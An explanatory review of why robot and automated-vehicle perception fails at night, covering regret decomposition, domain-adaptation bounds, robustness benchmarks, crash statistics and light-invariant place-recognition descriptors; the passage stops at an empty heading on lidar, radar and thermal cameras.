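When a robot does badly at night, its designers need to know whether its features or its use of them is to blame. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a policy into a recognition part ρ, which turns images into features, and a decision part π, which turns features into actions. V(ρ, π) is the expected total reward of the two together. For a robot with parts ρ₀ and π₀, they define

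recognition regret = max over ρ and π of V(ρ, π) − max over π of V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max over π of V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is the reward the robot would lose because of its features' limits, even if it used them as well as possible. Decision regret is the further reward it loses by not making the best use of those features. Their sum is the difference between the reward of the best possible policy and the reward the robot earns.

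Over 10,000 sections by day and 10,000 at night, the best policy at dark patches is to drive on by day and detour at night, which loses 900 + 376 = 1,276 minutes. A robot that always drives on loses 1,800 minutes, 524 more. If its features include the light, all 524 minutes are decision regret, and its designers can remove them by retraining the decision part. If its features leave out the light, the robot can do no better than always driving on, since always detouring would lose 2,320 minutes. The 524 minutes are then recognition regret, which retraining the decision part cannot remove.

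Hüyük and colleagues tested their definitions in small mazes where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. During training, the door was always red if it was in the north of a wall, green in the centre and blue in the south. In the test mazes, every door was grey. To measure decision regret, they retrained only the decision part in the test mazes and recorded the gain. Recognition regret was the further gain from training both parts there. They scaled the results so that the total could not exceed one.

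| What the agent received | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Images with false doors in the same colour | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Images with all keys and doors painted grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All three agents did almost perfectly in training. The agent trained on normal images learned features that included both the door's position and its colour, and its decision part treated a grey door as a new situation. Hüyük and colleagues call such features over-specific. The agent trained with false doors could find the real door only by its colour, so its features, which they call under-specific, were of little use once the colour was gone. For the third agent, painting everything grey removed the misleading colour and left the door's position visible.

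The researchers designed the image filters to produce each kind of failure, so the results show that the method can distinguish them, but not how often either occurs in robots. The results also varied widely. For normal images, the recognition regret was 0.264, with a reported spread of 0.388. The method requires training in the new condition, so it could be used to explain the patrol robot's failures at night but not to predict them.

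### A bound on the error at night

It is cheap to collect night images if nobody has to label them. Ideally, designers could combine these with labelled day images to predict a model's error at night. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this kind for models that answer yes or no, such as a hole detector. They call the training condition the source domain S and the new condition the target domain T. For any model h in a class H of possible models,

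ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of day images that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the same for night images.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the day and night images differ for models in the class H. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree by day and how often they disagree at night. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, because it only requires comparing the models' outputs with each other.

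The last term, λ, is the sum of the day error and night error of the best joint model, which is the model in H with the lowest such sum. If λ is large, no model in H works well in both conditions.

The proof is short. At night, h can be wrong only on images where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. By day, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their day errors. Going from day to night raises this rate by at most half the divergence. Adding these amounts gives the bound. (With a finite number of images, there is one more term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number grows.)

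Suppose a hole detector is wrong on 3% of day images. The model with the lowest combined error is wrong on 2% of day images and 4% of night images, so λ, the sum of the two, is 6%. Suppose also that the rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most 15 percentage points between day and night. Then the detector is wrong on at most 3 + 15 + 6 = 24% of night images.

The bound becomes useless if the models can separate day images from night images perfectly. For example, one model might always output "no hole" while another outputs "hole" whenever the image is darker overall than some threshold. If every night image is below the threshold and every day image is above it, the two models give the same output for every day image and different outputs for every night image. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the bound is at least 100%, which even the worst possible model satisfies. Day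 is easy to tell from night, so any class of neural networks flexible enough to find holes in camera images will almost certainly contain such a pair.

The bound can be high even when day and night images are not perfectly separable. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate the divergence between them by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the best such classifier is wrong on 10% of day images and 10% of night images, half the divergence is 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the bound is at least 80%.

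A model can still work when the bound is useless. A detector that relies on the shape of a hole's rim might work equally well by day and at night, even though day and night images are perfectly separable. The divergence is large because it depends on the worst pair of models in the class, whether or not the robot uses either of them.

Some methods therefore lower the divergence by training a network to produce features that look alike in both conditions. But this can raise λ if interpreting the features requires information about the light. At the hedge, a robot that received only the difference in brightness would have to use one rule for both conditions. Any rule that was right by day would be wrong at night, so λ would be 100%.

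The bound also gives all errors equal weight. Among the 10,000 sections of path at night, a detector that never reports a hole makes 200 errors. One that reports a hole at every dark patch makes 216, of which 196 are false alarms, but the robot loses far less time with it. Designers also need labelled night images to calculate λ, and with those images they could measure the model's error at night directly.

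## How much performance robots lose when conditions change

Since theory puts only a loose limit on a model's error at night, researchers measure the drop in performance directly. They train a policy in one condition, run it in another and compare its scores in the two.

### Driving with one, two or three changes

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained neural networks to drive from camera images in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. They labelled each scene by five factors: country or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of the networks only on country roads on dry summer days with cars. Each test changed one, two or three of the factors and kept the others as they were in training. A test that changes only day to night therefore isolates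 the effect of night, except that the recorded drives may also differ in ways the labels don't cover, such as how sharply the road bends.

The network controlled the car throughout, for 100 episodes per condition. An episode lasts up to 200 steps (6.7 seconds at 30 steps per second) and counts as a success if it runs to the end. The table gives average performance losses relative to each network's score in the condition it was trained in.

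| What changed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Country to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Country to city, day to night | 29% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81% |
| Country to city, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 83% |

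Changing only from day to night reduced performance as much as moving from the country to the city, and over four times as much as rain. Changing from night to day reduced it by 67%, so darkness can't be the whole problem, and an unfamiliar kind of light also lowers performance.

Two changes together can cause a smaller loss than either one alone. Night and the city each left 69% of successes intact. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 69% of that 69%, or about 48%, a loss of 52%. The measured loss was 29%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness removes. One of their best networks succeeded in 61% of city episodes by day and 85% by night, which fits that explanation, though the night recordings may also have come from easier streets.

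Night combined with a change from spring to summer caused a far larger loss, 81%, but part of that may be due to the network. This test requires a network trained in spring, and spring training gave the weakest results of the three seasons that Mallak and Maalouf compared directly. The largest loss from any single change, 85% from autumn to spring, may also be partly due to the network, because the autumn-trained network they describe had learned from only one recording.

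### Training choices that reduced the loss

The most effective choice was to use visual features that a large network had already learned from huge collections of general images. Mallak and Maalouf took such features from three existing networks (DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2), left them unchanged and trained only a small driving network on top. Averaged over all changed conditions, the success rate was between 84% and 89% with these features, compared with 57% for the same kind of driving network without them. With BLIP-2 features, the network still succeeded in 92% of country episodes at night, so the 31% average loss for night does not apply to every robot.

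BLIP-2 is also slow, taking about 2.4 seconds per decision. The simulator waits for each decision, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 33 m in that time. DINO features took about 40 milliseconds and gave 84%, so they are the more realistic option.

Adding night recordings to the training set helped less consistently. The BLIP-2 network improved from 61% to 70% in the city by day and from 85% to 89% in the city at night, and lost less than two percentage points in its original training condition. But on country roads at night with animals, it fell from 86% to 81%. Each condition was tested with 100 episodes, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. The published table has no score for the network trained with night recordings on ordinary country roads at night, which would have been the most direct test.

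More data of the same kind also brought only a modest gain. According to the paper's summary, going from 5 recordings to 14 added 11.8 percentage points, but the 5 were from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A network trained on 5 winter recordings with snow scored 98% when one factor changed, against 65% for summer training, but its average over all changed conditions was slightly lower. These figures combine several kinds of change, so they don't show that training on snow helps a car drive in the dark.

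Giving the network 16 consecutive images instead of one did not help. After one change, the single-image network's score fell from 100% to 63%, and the score of one multi-image network fell from 61.0% to 60.5%. Mallak and Maalouf call the multi-image networks more resilient to a first change because of that small loss. But the multi-image network lost little because it was poor from the start, so a loss should always be read together with the score before the change.

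### Light, camera position and layout for robot arms

Robot arms usually work indoors, where researchers can change the light without changing anything else. Many recent arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on simulated tabletop tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO. They changed one of seven factors at a time and measured the share of tasks the arm completed. For light, they varied its strength, direction, colour and shadows.

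The table shows the success rate under unchanged conditions, followed by the loss in percentage points for four of the factors. The last row averages all ten models.

| Model | Unchanged | Light | Camera position | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 51.2 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 11.3 | 37.4 | 4.7 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 27.1 | 78.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 |
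| π0 | 94.2 | 14.6 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 23.8 |
| Average of ten | 90.6 | 29.6 | 62.1 | 23.1 | 29.7 |

On average, these arms lost about twice as much performance when the camera was moved as when the lighting changed. Starting the arm in a different pose caused a similarly large loss (60.1 points). Unlike a change in lighting, moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, so a model that has learned to reach towards a certain part of the image reaches for the wrong place.

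How much performance a robot loses depends heavily on its cameras, as the second and third rows show. They compare two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one with a camera on the arm's wrist and one without, and the version without it lost more than twice as much when the light changed. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames, three models that still had the wrist camera completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell close to zero. They conclude that the wrist camera's close view stays fairly stable when the light changes. That holds for the changes they simulated, but in a dark room the wrist camera, like the fixed one, would need a lamp.

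Newer models cope better with changed light but still do poorly when the geometry changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them under the same kinds of change. It reports average success of 58% with a moved camera and 60% with a changed robot, and describes changes of light as having little effect. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model π0.5 lost only 0.8 points under changed light and the paper's own model lost 1.6, but the latter lost 78.8 with a moved camera.

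One recent system did have trouble when the light changed. It completed 76.5% of tasks, and 94.1% after receiving video demonstrations, the largest gain for any factor (*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, 2026). But those percentages match 13 and 16 successes out of 17, so the whole gain may come from three trials.

Rankings of this kind also depend on how much the researchers change each condition. There is no common unit for comparing a 20 cm camera movement with a halving of the light, and a benchmark with dimmer lamps and smaller camera movements could reverse the order. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another robot-arm benchmark, includes 19 kinds of change, but its lighting test varies the colour of the light, which is very different from the change from day to night.

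Real night also changes several of these factors at once, adding noise and blur as well as dimming the light. LIBERO-Plus groups blur and similar image distortions under a separate factor, sensor noise, which lowered the ten models' scores by 39.8 points on average, more than light did. A test that only dims a simulated lamp therefore leaves out some of the most harmful effects of darkness. VISTA's recorded drives should be more realistic in this respect, but if the network steers differently from the original driver, the headlamp beam in the recording presumably still points where that driver aimed it.

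### Crashes of automated vehicles in the dark

Cars on public roads drive in real darkness, but crash reports seldom come with the number of miles driven in the dark. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. They used the crash reports that US companies must file, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

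Of Waymo's crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn against concluding that Waymo's cars do worse at night, because they had no mileage broken down by lighting. Taxis may drive more at night than other cars do.

The missing mileage data could change the conclusion. The table assumes that people drive 20% of their miles in the dark and shows what the same crash counts would mean for three possible values of Waymo's share. A result of 1 means equal crash rates.

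| Waymo's miles in the dark (assumed) | Waymo against people, dark | Waymo against people, light | Waymo in the dark against Waymo in the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.26 | 2.7 |
| 35% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.3 |

In the first row, Waymo's cars crash six times as often per mile in the dark as in the light, and their advantage over people almost disappears at night. In the last row, darkness makes little difference to their crash rate, and their advantage is slightly larger at night. The published crash counts are consistent with both cases. The same problem affects *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which reports that 62% of 1,477 automated-vehicle crashes happened in daylight. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that incident reports are useful for spotting events, but safety comparisons need a measure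 of how much driving produced those events.

People also drive worse at night, which complicates comparisons between them and automated cars. Waymo (2026) reports that human fatal crash rates rise sharply late at night and at weekends, and names fatigue, darkness and impaired driving as causes. An automated car could therefore compare better with human drivers after midnight even if its own crash rate rose. To allow for this, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, sets out to build human benchmarks for each time of day from a new source of mileage data. This is Waymo's own research, and a human benchmark would still not show how much worse the car drives in darkness than by day.

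In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven ones by location and road type, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They found an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and suggested that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light.

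The study compares crashes only with other crashes and includes no crash-free driving, so that ratio does not mean that an automated car is five times as likely as a person to crash at dusk. Suppose that people and automated cars each drive 9 million miles in daylight and 1 million at dusk. If people have 36 crashes in daylight and 4 at dusk, and automated cars have 9 and 2, the odds ratio for dusk is (2/9)/(4/36) = 2. Yet the automated cars crash half as often as people at dusk. The ratio is above 1 only because they crash a quarter as often as people in daylight.

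The matching is another reason to doubt the result, because two crashes at the same place and time of day usually happen in similar light, which leaves few real differences in light to compare. Some of the effect may come from the season, or from companies and police describing the same twilight differently. In the full data, which also include cars with driver assistance, a smaller share of automated-vehicle crashes (3.5%) than of human-driven ones (4.9%) happened at dawn or dusk.

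The newer figures from Teoh and colleagues do not settle the question about dawn and dusk, because they count both as light. Abdel-Aty and Ding also singled out turning, with an odds ratio of about 2, but newer data seem to show the opposite. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on driverless vehicles with that in police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for the driverless vehicles. Jang points out that the two study designs address different questions and does not try to reconcile them.

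Crash counts are a poor measure of how well an automated vehicle detects its surroundings at night. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes for the US road safety regulator. In about 60% of the crashes where the automated system was engaged, the vehicle was standing still. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, another vehicle had run into the automated one. If such crashes are more common after dark, the cause may be that other drivers see less.

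### From correct images to completed routes

Many studies of robot vision at night test one component on individual images without running the robot. Place recognition scores, for instance, give the share of images matched correctly, but whether a robot completes its route also depends on where the errors fall.

Two runs with the same image score can end differently. Suppose the patrol robot takes an image every 0.2 m along a 200 m path and fails to match 10% of its 1,000 images at night. If the failures are scattered, odometry covers each gap of 0.2 m and the robot finishes. If all 100 failures fall under one unlit row of trees, the robot drives 20 m without visual correction. At the drift that Krajník and colleagues measured, about a metre per 25 m lap, it would be roughly 0.8 m off the path by the end of that stretch.

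Conversely, a component can score well while the robot does poorly on its task. In *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024) trained programs to detect doors, and whether they are open, from the camera of an indoor service robot. They argue that the usual computer-vision metrics are poorly suited to robots, and they also measured how well the robot could work out which parts of a building it could reach. If a detector has a 95% chance of being right about each door and its errors are independent, it will be right about all ten doors on a corridor only about 60% of the time.

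Running the robot avoids this problem, but short runs can still miss rare failures. The BLIP-2 network succeeded in 92% of its 6.7-second episodes on country roads at night. At that rate, about 43 of the 540 episodes in an hour would end early. Even its perfect score in its training condition is weak evidence of safety, because the test covered only 100 episodes, or 11 minutes of driving. A network that fails in 3% of episodes, or 16 times an hour, still has about a 5% chance of completing all 100.

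## Features that stay the same across lighting conditions

Robots perform worse at night partly because the features they rely on change with the light, so researchers have looked for features that don't. A feature is invariant to light if it has the same value for the same scene in any lighting. Designers can get closer to this by deriving the feature from the physics of light, varying the lighting in the training images, turning each night image into a day image, or training a network on several images of each place. They often test the result on visual place recognition.

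### From an image to a place

Milford and Fischer (2026), in *Going Places*, describe how place recognition usually works. A neural network turns each image of a known place into a vector, or list of numbers, called a descriptor, which the robot stores. A descriptor may have from 500 to 50,000 numbers. To find out where it is, the robot computes the descriptor of its current image, called the query, and looks for the most similar stored descriptor. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If both have length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

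Suppose the patrol robot uses descriptors of only two numbers and has mapped two places at night, the gate as (0, −1) and the bench as (−0.96, −0.28). By day, an image of the gate has the descriptor (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to the stored gate is 0.96 × 0 + 0.28 × (−1) = −0.28, and its similarity to the stored bench is −1. Both values are low because the light has changed, but the gate's is higher, so the robot correctly picks the gate.

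Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the most similar stored image shows the right place. A match often counts as right if it is within 25 m of the query's true position, which is too coarse for steering. A robot therefore usually needs a further step that compares the query with the matched images in detail to find its exact position. Quemada-Torres and colleagues tested such a system indoors with a map made on cloudy days and three test runs, two of them at night. Its median error was 8 cm, compared with 26 cm for an older system that used descriptors alone. A wrong match while a robot is building its map can also do lasting damage. Milford and Fischer give the example of two similar corridors in different buildings, which the mapping software may place at the same position, warping the whole map.

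Scores depend heavily on the test. *AdaptVPR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent methods with a Recall@1 of 98% to 99% on SVOX, a dataset that includes night, rain and snow. On SF-XL-Night, where the program must match each of 466 night images against 2.8 million stored ones, the same four methods score between 47% and 54%. The patrol robot's task is easier because it can use odometry to estimate which part of the path to search.

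### Colour invariants

In 2021, Lengyel and colleagues developed the best-known physics-based approach to day and night by building a rule about reflected light into a network trained only on day images. The brightness of a matte surface is the light that falls on it multiplied by the share it reflects. If a pale stone has a brightness of 200 and the path beside it 100, a tenth of the light gives them 20 and 10. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 10, but the difference divided by their average stays at 0.67.

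Their network has an extra first layer that makes this calculation throughout the image. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one number for intensity and two for colour. It then measures how quickly each number changes horizontally and vertically, and divides these six rates by the intensity. The layer squares the results and adds them to make a single map of edges, then puts the map on a logarithmic scale and adjusts it to a standard average and spread. It also smooths the image to suppress noise, by an amount learned in training.

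Lengyel and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object in day photographs. The table shows the networks' accuracy on night photographs, with and without random changes to the brightness and colour of the training images.

| Training images | Ordinary network | Network with the invariant layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 36% | 54% |
| Randomly altered | 48% | 60% |

By day, all four networks scored between 79% and 81%, so the layer cost nothing there. It closed only part of the gap, however, and real night images can be worth more. In a test on street scenes, where a network has to label every pixel, the layer raised the score at night from 34.1 to 41.6, while the best method that also trained on night images scored 49.4. In place recognition, it raised the Recall@1 of the strongest descriptor tested from 91% to 93% on a day-night dataset from Tokyo. (All these networks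 are now several generations old.)

The calculation assumes matte, opaque surfaces and a single light that falls evenly on the scene, but a headlamp's light is uneven. Where its beam ends on the path, the brightness of the same gravel may drop from 200 to 20, and the layer detects a strong edge where there is no object. Dividing by intensity also can't recover detail hidden by noise in dark areas, because it scales the detail and the noise equally.

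Making the features invariant to more kinds of change did not help either. Lengyel and colleagues tried versions that were also invariant to shadows, but these missed edges between weakly coloured surfaces, amplified noise and did worse at night.

### Varied training images

Random changes to the training images raised the ordinary network's accuracy at night from 36% to 48%, without using any physics. If brightness varies at random while the correct answer stays the same, brightness no longer helps predict the answer, so the network learns to rely on something else. But darkening a day image doesn't add lit windows or a headlamp beam.

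Chen and colleagues therefore use image generators. A model that handles images and text first selects edits that suit a street photograph. Other programs then change the photograph's light or weather, add or remove vehicles and people, or do both. To check that the edited photograph still shows the same place, the system matches points between it and the original, and discards the edited version if too few matches fit the same geometry. It also discards photographs that have hardly changed. About a third of the candidates failed these checks, and 160,000 passed.

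Adding these images to the training set raised the Recall@1 of all four methods on SF-XL-Night by 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points, which is only about 8 to 15 of the 466 queries. The gains were larger, at 4.6 to 8.3 points, for matching summer and winter images of a railway line.

It is also unclear whether the artificial darkness caused the improvement at night. One of the four methods, BoQ, scored 48.3% on SF-XL-Night without any generated images. It scored 48.1% with images in which only the light and weather had changed, and 49.6% with images in which only the vehicles and people had changed. The last two results differ by only seven queries, which could be chance, but they are not evidence that a robot learns much about night from generated night scenes.

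*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) found that a runway detector trained only on artificial images got worse when those images included night scenes. Mixing real and artificial images gave more robust detectors. Training on artificial images is limited because it prepares a network only for the variations its designers can produce, and how well it does so depends on the quality of the images.

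### Translating night into day

A robot could instead convert each night image into a day image and keep using the features and map it already has. Chen and colleagues name CycleGAN and ToDayGAN as early programs for such translation. Both are now outdated, but their design shows how the method works. One network, the generator, turns night images into day images. Another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real day images, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Because few people have day and night photographs taken from exactly the same position, a further network turns the result back into a night image. Training penalises any difference between that image and the original, which makes the generator less likely to produce an unrelated daytime scene.

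The generator can still add details that aren't in the scene. A black area beside the path may be a hedge or an open gate, and the night image may not contain enough information to tell which. The generator fills it with whatever usually appears there by day, and the result looks realistic whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues warn that plausible edits can alter façades, windows and road layout, the details that identify a place. For the patrol robot, a generator trained mostly on undamaged sections of path might show smooth gravel where there is a hole.

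This risk is smaller when designers use a generator to produce training images, because they can check the images and discard faulty ones before the robot depends on them. A robot that translates night images into day images as it drives has no original day image to check the results against.

### Training on several images of each place

Most current place recognition methods learn from groups of images. A simple version uses a query q, a positive p that shows the same place in other conditions, and a negative n that shows a different place. With s for similarity and m for a chosen margin, the training loss is

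L = max(0, m + s(q, n) − s(q, p))

If the similarity is 0.4 for the positive and 0.6 for the negative, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.3. Training changes the network until the positive's similarity is at least 0.1 higher than the negative's, which brings the loss to zero. Newer methods commonly use a loss that compares many images at once and gives more weight to difficult pairs.

What a network learns depends on which images it compares during training. *From Gaming to Research* (2025) trained a network on day and night scenes from real streets and from the video game GTA V. When the query was a day image, both the positive (the same place) and the negative (a different place) were night images. Suppose the network adds 0.5 to the similarity of any two images taken in the same light. Neither candidate gets this bonus, so it does not change the loss. The network could therefore match day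 images to night images very well and still score a wrong place above the right one if the map includes an image of the wrong place in the same light as the query.

### A test that exposes reliance on light

Robots often have maps with mixed lighting, for example when one robot maps half a town by day and another maps the rest at night. In *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, Kim, Jung and Kim (2026) tested whether eleven published methods can ignore the lighting in such a map, an ability they call condition blindness.

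When every stored image comes from the night, the usual test doesn't measure a preference for day images, because the preference affects all candidates equally and leaves their order unchanged. Kim and colleagues therefore kept the usual queries and stored images but added distractors, which are images of other places taken in the query's condition. For the patrol robot, a day image of the bench might have the descriptor (0, 1). Its similarity to the day query from the gate is 0.28, higher than the −0.28 of the night image from the gate. The robot now picks the bench, although its network and its two earlier images haven't changed.

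The experiments used six datasets. RobotCar matches 6,021 day images from Oxford streets to 7,513 night images, and Nordland matches summer to winter along a railway. The others compare day with night on a campus, morning with afternoon, modern with historical photographs, and overcast images with Street View. The table gives the percentage of correct top matches for RobotCar and Nordland. "Far distractors only" means that every distractor is more than 100 m from the query on RobotCar and more than 1,000 video frames away on Nordland.

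| Method | RobotCar, no distractors | RobotCar, all distractors | RobotCar, far distractors only | Nordland, no distractors | Nordland, far distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyLoc | 95.9 | 4.2 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| EigenPlaces | 91.5 | 37.0 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 18.7 |
| CosPlace | 91.5 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 47.8 | 18.7 |
| MixVPR | 89.9 | 32.5 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 12.4 |
| CricaVPR | 98.8 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 83.4 | 28.1 |
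| SelaVPR | 98.2 | 71.3 | 94.7 | 77.5 | 26.9 |
| MegaLoc | 98.8 | 79.7 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 79.5 |
| SALAD | 99.2 | 83.1 | 99.2 | 84.1 | 43.3 |
| SALAD-CM | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 91.1 |
| BoQ | 99.5 | 85.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 54.4 |
| SelaVPR++ | 99.4 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 |

AnyLoc and SelaVPR++ are only 3.5 points apart in the usual test on RobotCar. With distractors, AnyLoc falls to 4.2% and SelaVPR++ to 92.0%.

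The matching light appears to have caused the falls in score, which the larger number of stored images does not explain. When Kim and colleagues replaced stored images with distractors instead of adding them, the scores changed by only 0.2 points on average. Night distractors also had little effect on the day queries from RobotCar.

Some of the fall comes from near misses. A distractor counts as wrong if it lies more than 25 m from the query, and on RobotCar the distractors ranked above the correct image were typically about 27 m away, where much of the same street is still in view. Removing every distractor within 100 m brings SelaVPR++ back to 99.4%, so near misses account for its whole loss of 7.4 points. AnyLoc recovers only 16.0 of the 91.7 points it lost. Its remaining errors place the robot in a different part of the city, mostly because the lighting in those images matches the query's.

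AnyLoc uses features from DINOv2, a large network trained on general images, and adds no training on places. BoQ uses a smaller version of DINOv2 but trains on street images of the same places. Far distractors barely affect it on RobotCar. Such general features helped Mallak and Maalouf's driving networks a great deal, but they evidently still carry a lot of information about the light.

The choice of training images also matters. SALAD and SALAD-CM have the same design, but SALAD-CM was trained on more data and on groups of similar-looking images. On Nordland with far distractors, it scored 91.1%, compared with 43.3% for SALAD. Even so, most methods that handled night images on RobotCar still scored much lower when matching between summer and winter. Between morning and afternoon, every method except AnyLoc lost less than 2.5 points.

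### Projecting out the light

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair existing descriptors without retraining the networks. They used iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information about gender from the vectors that language programs use for words. It needs a set of descriptors labelled by condition, here day or night, and repeats three steps:

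1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the condition. This gives a direction w, of length one, along which day and night descriptors differ.
2. Remove that direction from every descriptor x by computing x′ = x − (w · x)w, where w · x is the sum of the products of their entries.
3. Fit a new classifier to the results and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing or a set number of rounds is over.

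For the patrol robot's descriptors, the classifier finds w = (0.6, 0.8). The day image of the gate, (0.96, 0.28), gives w · x = 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.8. The day image of the bench also gives 0.8, and both night images give −0.8. After one step, the day image of the gate becomes

(0.96, 0.28) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, −0.36)

The night image of the gate also becomes (0.48, −0.36), and both images of the bench become (−0.48, 0.36). The similarity between the two images of the gate is now 1, and the robot picks the gate again.

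One step is enough here because only one direction in the example encodes light. Real descriptors spread lighting information over many directions, so Kim and colleagues ran 35 steps. They fitted the projection on 10% of each route and tested it on the rest. The table shows the percentage of top matches that were correct with far distractors, before and after the projection.

| Method | RobotCar before | RobotCar after | Nordland before | Nordland after |
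|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyLoc | 20.7 | 89.5 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| EigenPlaces | 59.3 | 81.3 | 20.6 | 39.0 |
| CosPlace | 61.4 | 80.4 | 20.4 | 38.6 |
| CricaVPR | 94.1 | 95.4 | 30.8 | 66.3 |
| BoQ | 99.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 |

AnyLoc gained most on RobotCar, but still reached only 40.7% with nearby distractors included. It remained almost useless on Nordland, where its descriptors matched few places across the seasons even without distractors. Removing the season from a descriptor cannot add information about the place that the descriptor lacks.

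Kim and colleagues also tried the projection on a map that combined a day run over half the RobotCar route with a night run over the other half. They fitted it on the 10% of the route that both runs covered. Recall@1 rose for every method that had struggled with far distractors and barely changed for the rest. The robot only has to project its stored descriptors. When it compares a new query with them, any part of the query that lies along a removed direction is multiplied by zero and can't affect the ranking.

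The projection needs images from both conditions, so it can't help the patrol robot on its first night. Kim and colleagues leave open how to apply it to maps with more than two conditions. The projection also removes only the information a linear classifier can use. After Ravfogel and colleagues projected gender out of word vectors, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85% accuracy.

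Repeated projection can also remove more than necessary. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each round shortens the vectors, until nothing is left. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between group averages, gave word vectors similar protection and changed their other information less.

### When the robot needs to know about the light

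A robot may lose information it needs if none of its features reflect the lighting. Suppose the patrol robot can detect a hole from 6 m away by day and from 3 m by headlamp. It takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s², so at v m/s it needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop. Its highest safe speed is 3 m/s by day and 2 m/s at night. If its features are identical in both conditions, it can't tell which limit applies. It also can't take into account that a dark patch is probably a shadow by day but quite likely a hole under its headlamp.

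This is a good reason not to base every decision on invariant features, but the robot can still use them for place recognition, because the gate is in the same place at noon and at midnight. The robot can use invariant descriptors to find its position and pass the light level separately to the part that sets its speed. It can get the light level by storing the value w · x that projection removes, which in the example is 0.8 by day and −0.8 at night.

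A harder problem arises when light and place are correlated in the data. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a similar case by removing information about the writer's dialect from a program that judged whether tweets were happy or sad. Accuracy hardly changed when dialect and mood were unrelated (76% before, 75% after), but it fell from 84% to 67% when 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect. Some of that drop came from losing dialect as a shortcut, but 67% is also well below 75%, which suggests that the removal also took out useful information about mood.

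The same could happen to a robot whose day images all come from a wood and whose night images all come from a lawn. A classifier could tell the two sets apart by the trees, and projection would then remove information about trees from the descriptors. Fitting the classifier on a stretch mapped in both conditions, as Kim and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

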